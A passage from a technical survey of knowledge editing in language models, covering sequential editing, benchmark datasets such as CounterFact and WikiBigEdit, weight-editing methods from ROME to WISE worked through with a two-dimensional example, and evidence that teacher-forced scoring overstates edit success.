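In single editing, researchers apply each edit to a fresh copy of the original model and test it at once. In sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, each edit starts from the model that the previous one produced. For the edit at step t,

- single editing: fₜ = E(f₀, eₜ)
- sequential editing: fₜ = E(fₜ₋₁, eₜ)

Suppose engineers edit a model in March to add Rey's appointment, then make 400 edits about other companies by December. A single-editing test checks whether the model names Rey immediately after the March edit. A sequential test checks again in December, when later edits may have damaged the earlier one, and compares the model's answers to unrelated questions with its answers before the March edit. The sequential test is much closer to how a company would maintain a model.

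Sequential editing also exposes a gap in the definition of reliability. If Rey leaves in November and Norvik appoints someone else, the list of edits contains two answers to "Who is Norvik's chief executive?" No model can give both, so a reliability score averaged over every edit cannot reach 100%. The tester must either delete the older edit from the list or add a date to each question.

### Datasets of changes that never happened

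Two of the most widely used datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact, do not record changes in the world. CounterFact has about 20,000 entries and replaces true facts with false ones. A similar edit for Norvik might change its headquarters from Oslo to Lisbon. False targets are useful because the unedited model is unlikely to give them, so if the edited model says "Lisbon", the edit is almost certainly the reason. According to Zhang, Yao and colleagues, such edits are also harder to make, because the model initially gives the false answer a lower probability than the true one.

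The consequences of a false target are difficult to test, however. If an edit moves Norvik to Lisbon, nobody can look up whether its staff moved too or whether it pays Portuguese tax, because the move never happened. A false fact also has no starting date, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a method preserves what was true before the change. Success on CounterFact is therefore good evidence that a method can overwrite a stored answer, but weaker evidence that it can keep a model current.

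ZsRE began in 2017 as a set of questions for extracting facts from text, and knowledge-editing researchers later adapted it. Its versions range from about 1,000 questions to more than 11,000. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) calls its edits synthetic, whereas *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as real-world data. Both descriptions are partly right, because many of the answers are true but the edits do not reflect actual changes in the world.

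True answers cause a different problem, because a model may already produce them before it is edited. Tang and colleagues put the ZsRE questions to five unedited models, which answered between 22% and 52% correctly. An editor that did nothing would therefore score 52% for reliability with the best of the five. Testers can still use ZsRE to check whether an edit still holds when a question is reworded, but they should first remove the questions that the unedited model answers correctly.

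### Streams of real changes

Thede and colleagues built WikiBigEdit from Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers maintain. Their program compares two copies of the database from different dates and extracts the new or changed triples. It discards unsuitable ones, including those with very long names and those where a subject and relation have more than one object. To test locality, it pairs each changed fact with a similar fact that should stay the same. It also links changed facts into two-step chains to test portability, such as from podcast to iPod (which podcasts are named after) to Apple (which makes the iPod). Language models turn the triples into questions and reword them, sometimes in the voice of a detective or a pirate, and a final filter removes faulty questions.

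The first version of WikiBigEdit has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches, covering February to July 2024. Before any editing, the five models tested could not correctly answer 82% of the questions. The benchmark's size makes it well suited to testing whether a method still works after a long sequence of edits. It is less useful for testing whether a model also updates the facts that follow from an edit, because only about 4% of the changed facts could be linked into chains.

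A change in Wikidata also may not reflect a change in the world. One of the questions is who supervised the doctoral studies of Omar Khayyám, a Persian scholar who died in the twelfth century. A volunteer presumably added or corrected that fact in 2024. WikiBigEdit therefore mixes updates, corrections and late additions, and only 10,409 of its pairs, about 2%, have dates that could help separate them. The rule against multiple objects may remove some of the most useful cases. If Wikidata lists both Lind and Rey as chief executives of Norvik, with dates for each, a filter that ignores the dates would discard both entries.

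Every question in CRAFT, a Chinese dataset that Tang and colleagues built, includes a date. The dataset has two parts. One contains 4,468 monthly figures from China's National Bureau of Statistics, on subjects such as transport and the money supply, from July 2024 to June 2025. The other contains 7,800 figures from the annual accounts of 390 listed companies for 2023 and 2024. The edits come in pairs, each with a question that requires both. For example, if the edits give a company's total assets as 2 million and its total liabilities as 1 million, the model should calculate a debt ratio of 0.5. Before editing, the five models answered at most 1.8% of the questions correctly.

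CRAFT also tests what Tang and colleagues call temporal locality. After an edit gives a medical company's total assets for 2024, the tester asks for the 2023 figure, and the model's answer should not change. This resembles asking who ran Norvik in January, except that the 2024 figure does not replace the 2023 one. Both remain true of their own years, so CRAFT tests adding dated facts more than replacing expired ones. It also differs in requiring only an unchanged answer, so a model that never knew the 2023 figure can pass by repeating the same wrong number.

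| Dataset | Size | New answers | Best suited to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | about 1,000 to 11,000 | Often true, with no event behind the edit | Rewording |
| CounterFact | about 20,000 | False | Overwriting a stored answer |
| WikiBigEdit | 506,035 | Recent changes to Wikidata, some about old facts | Long sequences of edits |
| CRAFT | 12,268 | Official figures, each with a date | Combining facts and keeping periods apart |

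Tests built from real changes in facts go out of date as newer models are trained on those changes. WikiBigEdit's first batches and the published version of CRAFT end before the 2026 cutoffs of current models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the training data for these models may have included many of the answers. Both teams automated data collection for this reason, and a tester can build a new set from later records. Tests that use false facts don't go out of date in this way, which helps explain why researchers still use them.

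### Accepting and resisting updates

Ren, Song and colleagues define the editing task with an example that changes Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya, a well-known false claim. The classical theories of belief change don't help exclude such claims because, as Bonanno notes, researchers usually interpret them on the assumption that new information is entirely reliable. Both revision and update always add the new statement to the resulting beliefs.

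A model that accepts every update is easy to correct but also easy to mislead. A model that resists claims contradicting its stored knowledge will reject some falsehoods, but it may also reject true updates, since these contradict stored knowledge too. For example, a model trained on text in which Lind runs Norvik may rate "Rey now runs Norvik" and the same sentence with an invented name as equally implausible.

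Suppose people propose 1,000 edits, of which 950 are true and 50 false. A fully compliant model accepts them all. A more resistant one rejects 80% of the false edits and 20% of the true ones, so it avoids 40 falsehoods but misses 190 updates. Resistance is worthwhile only if accepting a falsehood does more than 4.75 times as much harm as missing an update (190/40). If half of the proposed edits were false, the same model would avoid 400 falsehoods and miss 100 updates, and this threshold would fall to 0.25. How much a model should resist therefore depends on who can propose edits. A company whose staff check every change can use a compliant model, but a public chatbot that learned from anything its users told it would need to be more resistant.

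Whether a model can resist a new claim depends on how the claim reaches it. When a user asserts in conversation that Lind is still in charge, the model can compare the claim with other evidence, though the chatbots that gave up accurate climate answers under pressure did this badly. When an engineer changes the weights directly, the model cannot reject the change, so any checking has to happen beforehand. Making weights hard to edit would block honest engineers as well as malicious ones. Evidence about the source of a claim, such as a company filing or a signed announcement, separates true updates from false ones better than a general resistance to change does.

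### Authority, dates and completeness

The four tests take a list of edits as given and do not specify who may write it. WikiBigEdit in effect leaves this to Wikidata's volunteers, and CRAFT to a government statistics office and to companies reporting on themselves. Each of these sources works only for some facts. If Norvik's board splits and each side announces a different chief executive, the company's own statements cannot settle who holds the post. Erasing information raises a separate problem. Zhang, Yao and colleagues include a dataset for making models forget details such as a person's home address, and that person may have a claim to decide whether to make the edit even though the information is true.

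To retain facts that are no longer current, a model must store a date with each fact, and one date may not be enough. Norvik might announce Rey's appointment as chief executive in February, have him start in March and file the official notice in April. A model that stores only the announcement date will name him too early. To answer a question about "the current chief executive", the model also needs today's date, which its weights cannot supply. When Rey leaves, somebody must add an end date to his entry as well as his successor's name.

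There is also no agreed point at which an update is complete. Testers can ask about aliases, reversals and two-step chains but not about every consequence, and some apparent consequences don't follow from the edit. For example, Rey's appointment doesn't determine whether Lind kept her seat on the board. If the edited model outputs that she left the board, the answer might be correctly inferred from Norvik's rules, correct by chance, or a result of damage from the edit. The engineer would have to find out what happened to Lind before deciding whether to repair the model.

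## How editing methods rewrite a fact in the weights

To make a model name Tomas Rey instead of Ada Lind as Norvik's chief executive, an engineer has to decide which of the model's billions of weights to change, and by how much. Some methods calculate the change from a theory of where models store facts. Others train a second network to calculate it, and a third group keeps the original weights unchanged and adds new ones.

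### A layer as a memory

Today's language models are mostly transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden state, and every layer adds to it in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector on its own, by multiplying it by one matrix of weights, applying a simple nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix:

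k = f(W_in x), v = Wk

Here x is the layer's input, W_in is the first matrix, f is the nonlinear function, and W is the second matrix. Most editing methods treat W as a memory that maps a key k to the value v stored under it.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) gave the first detailed evidence for this view. They treated each entry of k as a separate memory, which gave their 16-layer model 4,096 memories per layer. They collected the training text that most strongly activated each of 160 memories, and annotators found a recurring pattern for every one, such as text ending in "substitutes" in a low layer or text about television shows in a high one. In the upper layers, a memory's value favoured the word that came next in its most strongly matching text in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

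The same experiments are evidence against the idea that each fact has its own entry. A typical input activated hundreds of memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes feed-forward layers entry by entry. The main editing methods instead use the whole vector k as the key, so that one matrix holds many overlapping associations.

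### Finding the layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers that matter with a technique called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
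3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved hidden state, at a chosen token and layer.

The indirect effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large effect means the state carries much of the information needed for the answer.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring hidden states had large effects in two places. One was the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring one hidden state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. At this token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6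 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the last token of the subject's name. There were exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows". Restoring the output of a single feed-forward layer had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten layers at a time. The tracing therefore pointed to a range of layers, but they next tested the conjecture that any one layer in that range could store a fact.

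Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. For 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they measured the tracing effect at each layer. They then used ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues based on their tracing results, to insert a false answer at nine layers. At ROME's usual layer, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

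One reason for caution is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held for other editing methods, other measures of success and a second dataset. Tracing hardly helped predict how well an edit would work even when the task was to erase or strengthen a known fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows where information travels while the model computes an answer, but that may not be the best place to edit. Tracing did locate a good token to edit, since edits work better at the end of the subject's name than elsewhere. But a successful edit at layer 6 is weak evidence that the old fact was stored there.

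### ROME: one fact as a constraint

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) computes a key and a value for the new fact. For the key k₁, it runs the model on short random texts that end in "Norvik" and averages the feed-forward key at the last token of the name. For the value v₁, it uses gradient descent to search for a vector that, when substituted for the layer's output at that token, makes the model complete "Norvik's chief executive is" with "Tomas Rey". The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Norvik is a".

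That penalty is needed because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Norvik's chief executive is", the hidden state at "Norvik" contains nothing about chief executives, so the key identifies the company but not which fact is being requested. The new value must carry everything the layer contributes about Norvik, with only one fact changed. The choice of key also explains why ROME's edits work in only one direction, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. The question "Which company does Tomas Rey run?" uses the key for Rey, which the edit was not designed to change.

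The next step is to change W so that it maps k₁ to v₁ and otherwise changes as little as possible. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys already stored in the layer and the columns of V₀ their values. ROME assumes that training has made W the best fit to these pairs, meaning that W minimizes the total squared error ‖WK₀ − V₀‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WC = V₀K₀ᵀ, where C = K₀K₀ᵀ.

The superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The matrix C measures how strongly the stored keys point in each direction. It is called their covariance, although the calculation does not subtract the mean. The full set of keys a model learned is unknown, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

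The new matrix Ŵ should minimize the same error under the condition that Ŵk₁ = v₁. The standard method for such problems adds the condition to the error, multiplied by an unknown vector Λ:

½‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk₁ − v₁)

Setting the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives ŴC = V₀K₀ᵀ + Λk₁ᵀ. Subtracting the equation for the old matrix leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk₁ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C and choosing Λ to satisfy the condition then gives

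Ŵ − W = r bᵀ, with r = v₁ − Wk₁ and b = C⁻¹k₁ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

The vector r is the desired change in value, and the vector b determines which keys the edit affects. The value at any key k changes by r times the dot product b·k. For the edited key k₁, this dot product is exactly 1, so its value changes by r. A column times a row is called a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

A two-dimensional example shows how an edit can change other facts. Let Norvik's key be k₁ = (0.6, 0.8), let another company's key be (1, 0), and let C be the identity matrix, meaning that stored keys point equally in all directions. Then b = (0.6, 0.8). The value for Norvik's key changes by (0.36 + 0.64)r = r, as intended, but the value for the other company's key also changes, by 0.6r. The model might now answer "Tomas Rey" when asked about that company's chief executive as well.

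ROME uses the covariance to limit this. Suppose the stored keys lie mostly along the first axis, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. Then b becomes about (0.10, 1.18), and the other company's value moves by only 0.10r. ROME avoids the most common directions among stored keys, but it protects the values of those keys only on average.

### MEMIT: many facts at once

An engineer with a thousand facts to change may find that exact conditions for all of them conflict or do too much damage. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT for this case. It puts the new keys in the columns of K₁ and the new values in the columns of V₁, and minimizes the errors on old and new pairs together:

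‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as ROME's objective with the exact condition relaxed into one more squared error. Setting the derivative to zero and again subtracting the equation for the old matrix gives

Ŵ − W = R K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁.

Each column of R is the desired change in value for one fact. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a number λ that the engineer chooses, typically 15,000. λ sets how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones. In ROME's formula, the scale of the covariance cancels out, so it has no such effect.

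In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT's formula gives b = (0.3, 0.4). The edited value moves only halfway to its target and the other company's value moves by 0.3r, so the edit is less successful but causes less interference.

MEMIT makes up some of the shortfall by spreading each edit over several layers, assuming that their contributions add up. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the hidden state after layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to produce a sixth of the required change, layer 4 to produce a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, which it edits to produce the rest.

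Edits in a batch can also interfere with each other. Suppose the engineer changes both Norvik's chief executive and its headquarters. The two edits have almost the same key because the key identifies only the company. But MEMIT computes a separate target value for each edit, and a matrix cannot map one key to two values, so the least-squares solution tends toward their average.

*EAMET* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) explains this interference in general terms. Edits made in a batch are better preserved when facts with similar keys also need similar changes in value. EAMET calculates the weight change as MEMIT does but chooses the target values differently. It searches for these values one fact at a time, with two penalties added to each search. Both penalties compare how similar the keys are with how similar the changes in value are, and the second focuses on the most similar keys.

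To support this account, Dai and colleagues used MEMIT to make 200 and then 1,000 edits to LLaMA2-7B. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 86.8%, while their total mismatch score rose from 79 to 554. However, the total would rise with more edits anyway. On Deepseek-7B, the score rose by nearly the same amount, from 68 to 562, but accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, so mismatch is probably only part of the explanation.

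### AlphaEdit: directions that leave other keys alone

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace MEMIT's trade-off with a restriction. They allow only changes that have no effect on the preserved keys. If P is a matrix for which PK₀ = 0, then for any change Δ,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

and every preserved key keeps its value. To build P, they compute K₀K₀ᵀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and find its eigenvectors, the independent directions along which the keys spread. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how much the keys use it. They keep the directions that the keys barely use, with eigenvalues below 0.01, as the columns of a matrix U, and set P = UUᵀ. Multiplying by P removes everything except these directions, which together approximate what mathematicians call the null space.

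The error on old facts then drops out of the objective, and AlphaEdit minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖².

The second term keeps the change small. The third protects the keys K_p of facts edited earlier. The solution is

ΔP = R K₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. It closely resembles MEMIT's formula with P added.

In the example, the only preserved key is (1, 0), so P keeps the second axis and removes the first. The smallest change that still moves the edited value by r has b = (0, 1.25). It works on the edited key, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and has no effect on the preserved one. The size of the weight change rises from 1 to 1.25 times the length of r. (The projector has to come from the preserved key alone. If keys used all directions equally, as an identity covariance implies, no direction would be free.)

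| Edit | b | Edited value moves by | Preserved value moves by | Size of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, C = identity | (0.60, 0.80) | r | 0.60r | 1.00 |
| ROME, C = 9 and 1 on the diagonal | (0.10, 1.18) | r | 0.10r | 1.18 |
| MEMIT, C₀ = identity | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.50r | 0.30r | 0.50 |
| AlphaEdit without the size penalty | (0, 1.25) | r | 0 | 1.25 |
| AlphaEdit with the size penalty | (0, 0.49) | 0.39r | 0 | 0.49 |

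The size penalty weakens the edit so much here because the example's keys are short. With longer keys it would matter less.

Projection requires a larger edit when the edited key is similar to the preserved keys. For an edited key of (0.99, 0.14), an edit that avoids the first axis must be about seven times as large as ROME's. If the edited key lay wholly in the preserved directions, AlphaEdit could not make the edit. The method therefore depends on the model having enough nearly unused directions, and on a sample of 100,000 facts being enough to identify them.

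The projection also protects keys rather than individual facts. Answers about another company stay the same if its key is among the preserved directions. But all facts about Norvik share a key whose value the edit deliberately changes, so the projection doesn't protect the facts about its headquarters or products. Whether the model keeps those facts still depends on how well the search for v₁ preserved everything else about the company.

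### A projector that changes with each edit

AlphaEdit computes its projector P once, before the first edit. Later edits can therefore disturb earlier ones, and only the penalty on K_p limits this. The penalty grows as edits accumulate, which makes each new fact harder to add. LangEdit instead recomputes the projector from all the keys after every edit. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is numerically unstable, because rounding errors swamp the small eigenvalues that determine which directions are free.

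EvoEdit instead removes from P only the directions that the latest edit used:

P_new = P_old − QQᵀ

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span P_oldK, where K holds the keys of the edit just made. The next update then needs no separate term for earlier edits:

Ŵ − W = R(K₁ᵀPK₁ + I)⁻¹K₁ᵀP

Lyu and colleagues prove that if Q includes every direction in P_oldK, the new projector protects exactly the original and edited keys. In practice they ignore directions with very small components, so the protection is approximate, and they prove a limit on the resulting error.

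Protecting earlier facts exactly leaves fewer directions for later edits. In two dimensions, the preserved key uses the first axis and the Norvik edit uses the second, so P becomes zero and no further edit is possible. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but each edit whose key is linearly independent of the earlier ones still uses up a free direction. MEMIT has no such hard limit, though each new fact introduces some error in the others.

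### Finetuning as a baseline

The simplest way to change a fact is to finetune the model on it. The engineer takes the prompt "Norvik's chief executive is" and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss −log p("Tomas Rey"), where p is the probability that the model gives to the new answer. The engineer doesn't need to know where the fact is stored, because the gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, shows how to adjust the weights. But the loss covers only this prompt, so finetuning can also reduce it by making the model more likely to say "Tomas Rey" about any company.

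One common remedy limits how far each weight may move. In tests by Meng and colleagues, this protected neighbouring facts better than plain finetuning, but the edit carried over to rewordings less often. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) object to the remedy in principle, because a transformer is highly nonlinear and a small change in its weights can produce a large change in its answers. In their survey of editing methods, Wang and colleagues find that finetuning a whole model can carry an edit over to related facts but easily disturbs unrelated ones.

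Low-rank finetuning keeps W fixed and learns a change of the form BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, a change of rank 8 has 160,000 adjustable numbers instead of 100 million. This saves memory and limits how complicated the change can be, but the low rank does not determine which keys the change affects. ROME's edit has rank one, lower than most low-rank finetuning, and it still moved the other company's value by 0.6r when the covariance was uninformative.

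Both kinds of finetuning can train on more than one sentence. Synthetic document finetuning, for example, uses many invented documents written as if the new fact were true.

### Editors that learn to edit

De Cao and colleagues trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to turn a requested edit into a weight change. Their KnowledgeEditor takes the text of the question, the old answer and the new answer, along with the finetuning gradient. For each weight matrix, it produces vectors that scale the gradient up or down, a correction to add to it, and a gate that can leave the matrix almost unchanged.

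De Cao and colleagues train an editor to make the new answer likely for the question and its rewordings, while limiting how much the model's answers to other questions may change. They limit changes to the outputs because they found that limits on the weights don't account for how the outputs change. The limit starts loose, and they tighten it by a fifth whenever more than 90% of edits succeed. The trained editor concentrated its changes in a small part of the model, although the training didn't require this, and that part was not the one with the largest gradients.

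*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, a method that made this approach practical for larger models. A network that transforms the gradient of a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix would have 100 million inputs and as many outputs. Even a linear version limited to rank-one edits would need two trillion parameters. MEND avoids this by using the fact that the gradient for one token is always the outer product of two vectors.

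To see why, let a layer compute y = Wu for one token, where u is its input. The weight in row i and column j affects the loss only through output i, and it enters that output multiplied by u_j. If δ_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to output i, the derivative with respect to the weight is therefore δ_i u_j. The whole gradient is

δuᵀ,

a column times a row, and so a rank-one matrix. For example, if u = (3, 4) and δ = (2, −1), its rows are (6, 8) and (−3, −4), both multiples of u. Instead of 100 million numbers, the editor needs only the 20,000 in u and δ. A prompt with several tokens gives one such matrix for each token, and the full gradient is their sum.

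MEND's network takes each pair (u, δ) and returns a new pair (ũ, δ̃). The edited matrix is

Ŵ = W − α Σ δ̃ũᵀ,

where the sum runs over tokens and α is a learned step size. The network starts out returning its input unchanged, so MEND begins as one step of ordinary finetuning. Training then improves it on many example edits. One part of the training loss rewards the new answer to a reworded question, and the other penalizes changes in the answers to an unrelated question.

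A plain gradient step changes W by a multiple of δk₁ᵀ. In the two-dimensional example, this changes the output for the key (1, 0) by 0.6 times as much as the output for the edited key, just as in ROME with an identity covariance. ROME corrects the row vector k₁ᵀ with C⁻¹, and AlphaEdit corrects it with P. MEND learns from examples how to correct both k₁ᵀ and δ, the vector that determines what the edit writes.

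MEND therefore doesn't require knowing where facts are stored. It relies on the gradient containing enough information to find them, on future edits resembling its training examples, and on the model staying close to the one it was trained on. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), MEND deteriorates as edits move the weights away from their original values, and eventually it can't edit at all. The survey also describes MALMEN, a related method that can edit thousands of facts at once.

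Two later methods keep the decomposed gradient and change how the editor learns. *PropMEND* (2025) changes the training losses so that an edit also carries over to facts that follow from it, and *HiEdit* (2026) applies hierarchical reinforcement learning to long sequences of edits.

### Adding parameters

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, which leaves the model's existing weights unchanged and attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry in the codebook has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that a past prompt produced just before that layer. When a new prompt arrives, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer works as before. In a text-generating model, the replacement happens at the prompt's last token.

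To add Rey's appointment, GRACE stores the hidden state for "Who runs Norvik?" as a key and trains a value by gradient descent until the model answers "Tomas Rey". If a later edit falls close to this entry and has the same answer, GRACE enlarges the entry's radius. If the answers differ, GRACE adds a second entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

The method assumes that questions with the same answer produce nearby hidden states. "Who is in charge at Norvik?" gets the new answer, "Rey", only if its hidden state falls inside the entry's radius. The hidden state for "Who ran Norvik in January?" may also fall inside the radius, in which case the model wrongly answers "Rey". An engineer can correct this with another entry, but only after noticing the mistake.

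Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, add a copy of one layer's W and finetune the copy on the edits, so that new facts can still generalize as facts in the weights do. For each prompt, WISE then has to choose between the original matrix W and the edited copy W′. It computes

‖(W′ − W)k‖,

the amount by which the edits would change the layer's output for that prompt's key, and uses the copy if this exceeds a threshold. Extra terms in the training loss push the number up for edited prompts and down for unrelated ones.

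In the two-dimensional example, ROME's edit with an identity covariance would score 1 for the edited key and 0.6 for the other company, in multiples of the length of r. If WISE's threshold lay between these scores, the other company would keep its original answer, so a side effect that damages facts in ROME would do no harm in WISE. But WISE sets the threshold to the lowest score among all edited prompts so far, so one edit with a low score lowers it for every prompt and may send unrelated questions to the copy.

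For long sequences, WISE divides the edits into groups and restricts each group to a random subset of the copy's weights. If each subset contains a fifth of the weights, any two subsets share about 4% of the copy's weights. WISE then merges the groups into one matrix with a technique that resolves conflicts where the subsets overlap. GRACE needs no merging, but its codebook grows with the number of separate edits. Other systems store new facts as text and add them to the prompt.

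### Changing the same fact twice

Suppose Rey leaves Norvik in November and the engineer has to replace him in the model. Norvik's key is much the same as it was in March, and several methods now treat it as one to protect.

AlphaEdit includes the March key in K_p, which holds the keys of earlier edits. If a single earlier edit used the same key, the objective penalizes changing the value as heavily as missing the new target, so the value moves at most halfway to that target. EvoEdit has already removed the key's direction from P, so if the new key is exactly the same, K₁ᵀP is zero and the weights don't change.

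GRACE fails in another way if the engineer reuses the exact prompt "Who runs Norvik?". The old and new entries are at distance zero from each other but have different answers, so the published rule sets both radii to zero. An entry applies only when the prompt's distance from it is smaller than its radius, so neither entry applies, and the original layer supplies its old answer, Ada Lind.

These results follow from the published formulas, and real systems may deviate from them. Keys vary a little with the random texts used to compute them, and edits to lower layers change the keys in higher ones. An engineer can also remove the March key from the protected set before making the November edit, but this requires a record of past edits kept outside the model. If the engineer has changed Norvik's headquarters in the meantime, removing the key also leaves that fact unprotected, because it depends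 on the same key.

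## What happens to edited models in tests

Papers that introduce an editing method usually report that nearly every edit succeeds. Scores fall sharply when testers let the edited model answer in its own words, ask about the consequences of an edit, or apply thousands of edits in a row. Three papers from 2026 describe methods that still work after long sequences of edits, but only one reports scores for freely written answers.

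### Accuracy and the scoring of edits

Most early tests of edited models used teacher forcing, which can give credit for edits that fail in ordinary use. In teacher forcing, the testing program supplies the correct tokens so far and checks only the model's next one. Suppose an engineer edits a model to complete "Norvik's chief executive is" with "Tomas Rey", which the model splits into the tokens "Tom", "as" and "Rey". In ordinary use, the model has to produce all three itself. In the test, if the model would begin with "Ada", the program marks the first token wrong but then supplies "Tom". After that, "as" is easy to guess and "Rey" may well follow. A model that would tell a user "Ada Lind" can therefore score two out of three. The test also stops at the end of the correct answer, so it doesn't detect when a model would continue "Tomas Rey" with "and Ada Lind".

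Scoring tokens separately overstates a model's accuracy even when its answer starts correctly. If the model gets each token of a four-token answer right 90% of the time when the earlier tokens are correct, it scores 90% but produces the whole answer only 66% of the time.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew edits from ordinary question-answering datasets and let the edited models write their answers freely. Single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 97% in earlier reports. Of the testing practices they examined, teacher forcing inflated the scores most. After 1,000 edits in sequence, the editing methods failed almost completely.

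In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) scored the same edited models both ways. They compared AlphaEdit with GLIME, their own method, which combines editing with preference training on unrelated examples. The scores measure reliability after the last edit in each dataset.

| Model and dataset | Method | Teacher forcing | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
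| Llama-3.1-8B, MQuAKE | AlphaEdit | 91.2% | 60.4% |
| | GLIME | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MQuAKE | AlphaEdit | 98.6% | 20.1% |
| | GLIME | 95.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 98.4% | 35.4% |
| | GLIME | 94.8% | 41.7% |

The gap ranges from 11 to 79 points, so readers can't correct older results by subtracting a fixed amount. Teacher forcing can also reverse a ranking, as it does for Qwen2.5-7B on both datasets. Some of the gap may come from scoring by string matching, which can reject a right answer in an unexpected form. On MQuAKE, Qwen2.5-7B edited with AlphaEdit did better on reworded questions (38.9%) than on the original prompts (20.1%), which would be strange if the score reflected only how well the edit worked.

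Early tests also had a flaw seen in Tang and colleagues' ZsRE results, which is that the model often had the right answer before the edit. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first checked for this in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Before any editing, Llama-2-7B correctly answered 37% of the questions in ZsRE, 47% in a set of recent Wikidata facts and 61% in a set of biographies. If 37% of the answers on a test are right before editing, an editor that scores 55% may have corrected only 29% of the errors (18 of the remaining 63 points). The flaw matters less for high scores, since an editor that scores 96% on the same test has corrected about 94% of the errors, provided it left the right answers alone.

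Huang and colleagues therefore collected more than 6,000 questions that their models got wrong, covering 26 topics in nine domains. They call all these wrong answers hallucinations, whatever the model's confidence. Methods with nearly perfect scores on the older datasets did much worse on these questions. GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged, and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt corrected more errors than the methods that rewrite weights. However, these two were often less likely to keep the corrected answer when a user insisted it was wrong.

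Editing can also disturb a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa et al., 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to their answers before and after editing. On tasks that require semantic understanding, accuracy tended to rise more than confidence did. For instance, if editing raises accuracy on some questions from 30% to 90% but average confidence only from 35% to 65%, the model becomes underconfident by 25 points. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but it can make a model abstain when its answer would be right. If the model in this example abstained whenever its confidence was below 75%, it would decline many of the questions that editing had enabled it to answer correctly.

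### Consistency and the consequences of an edit

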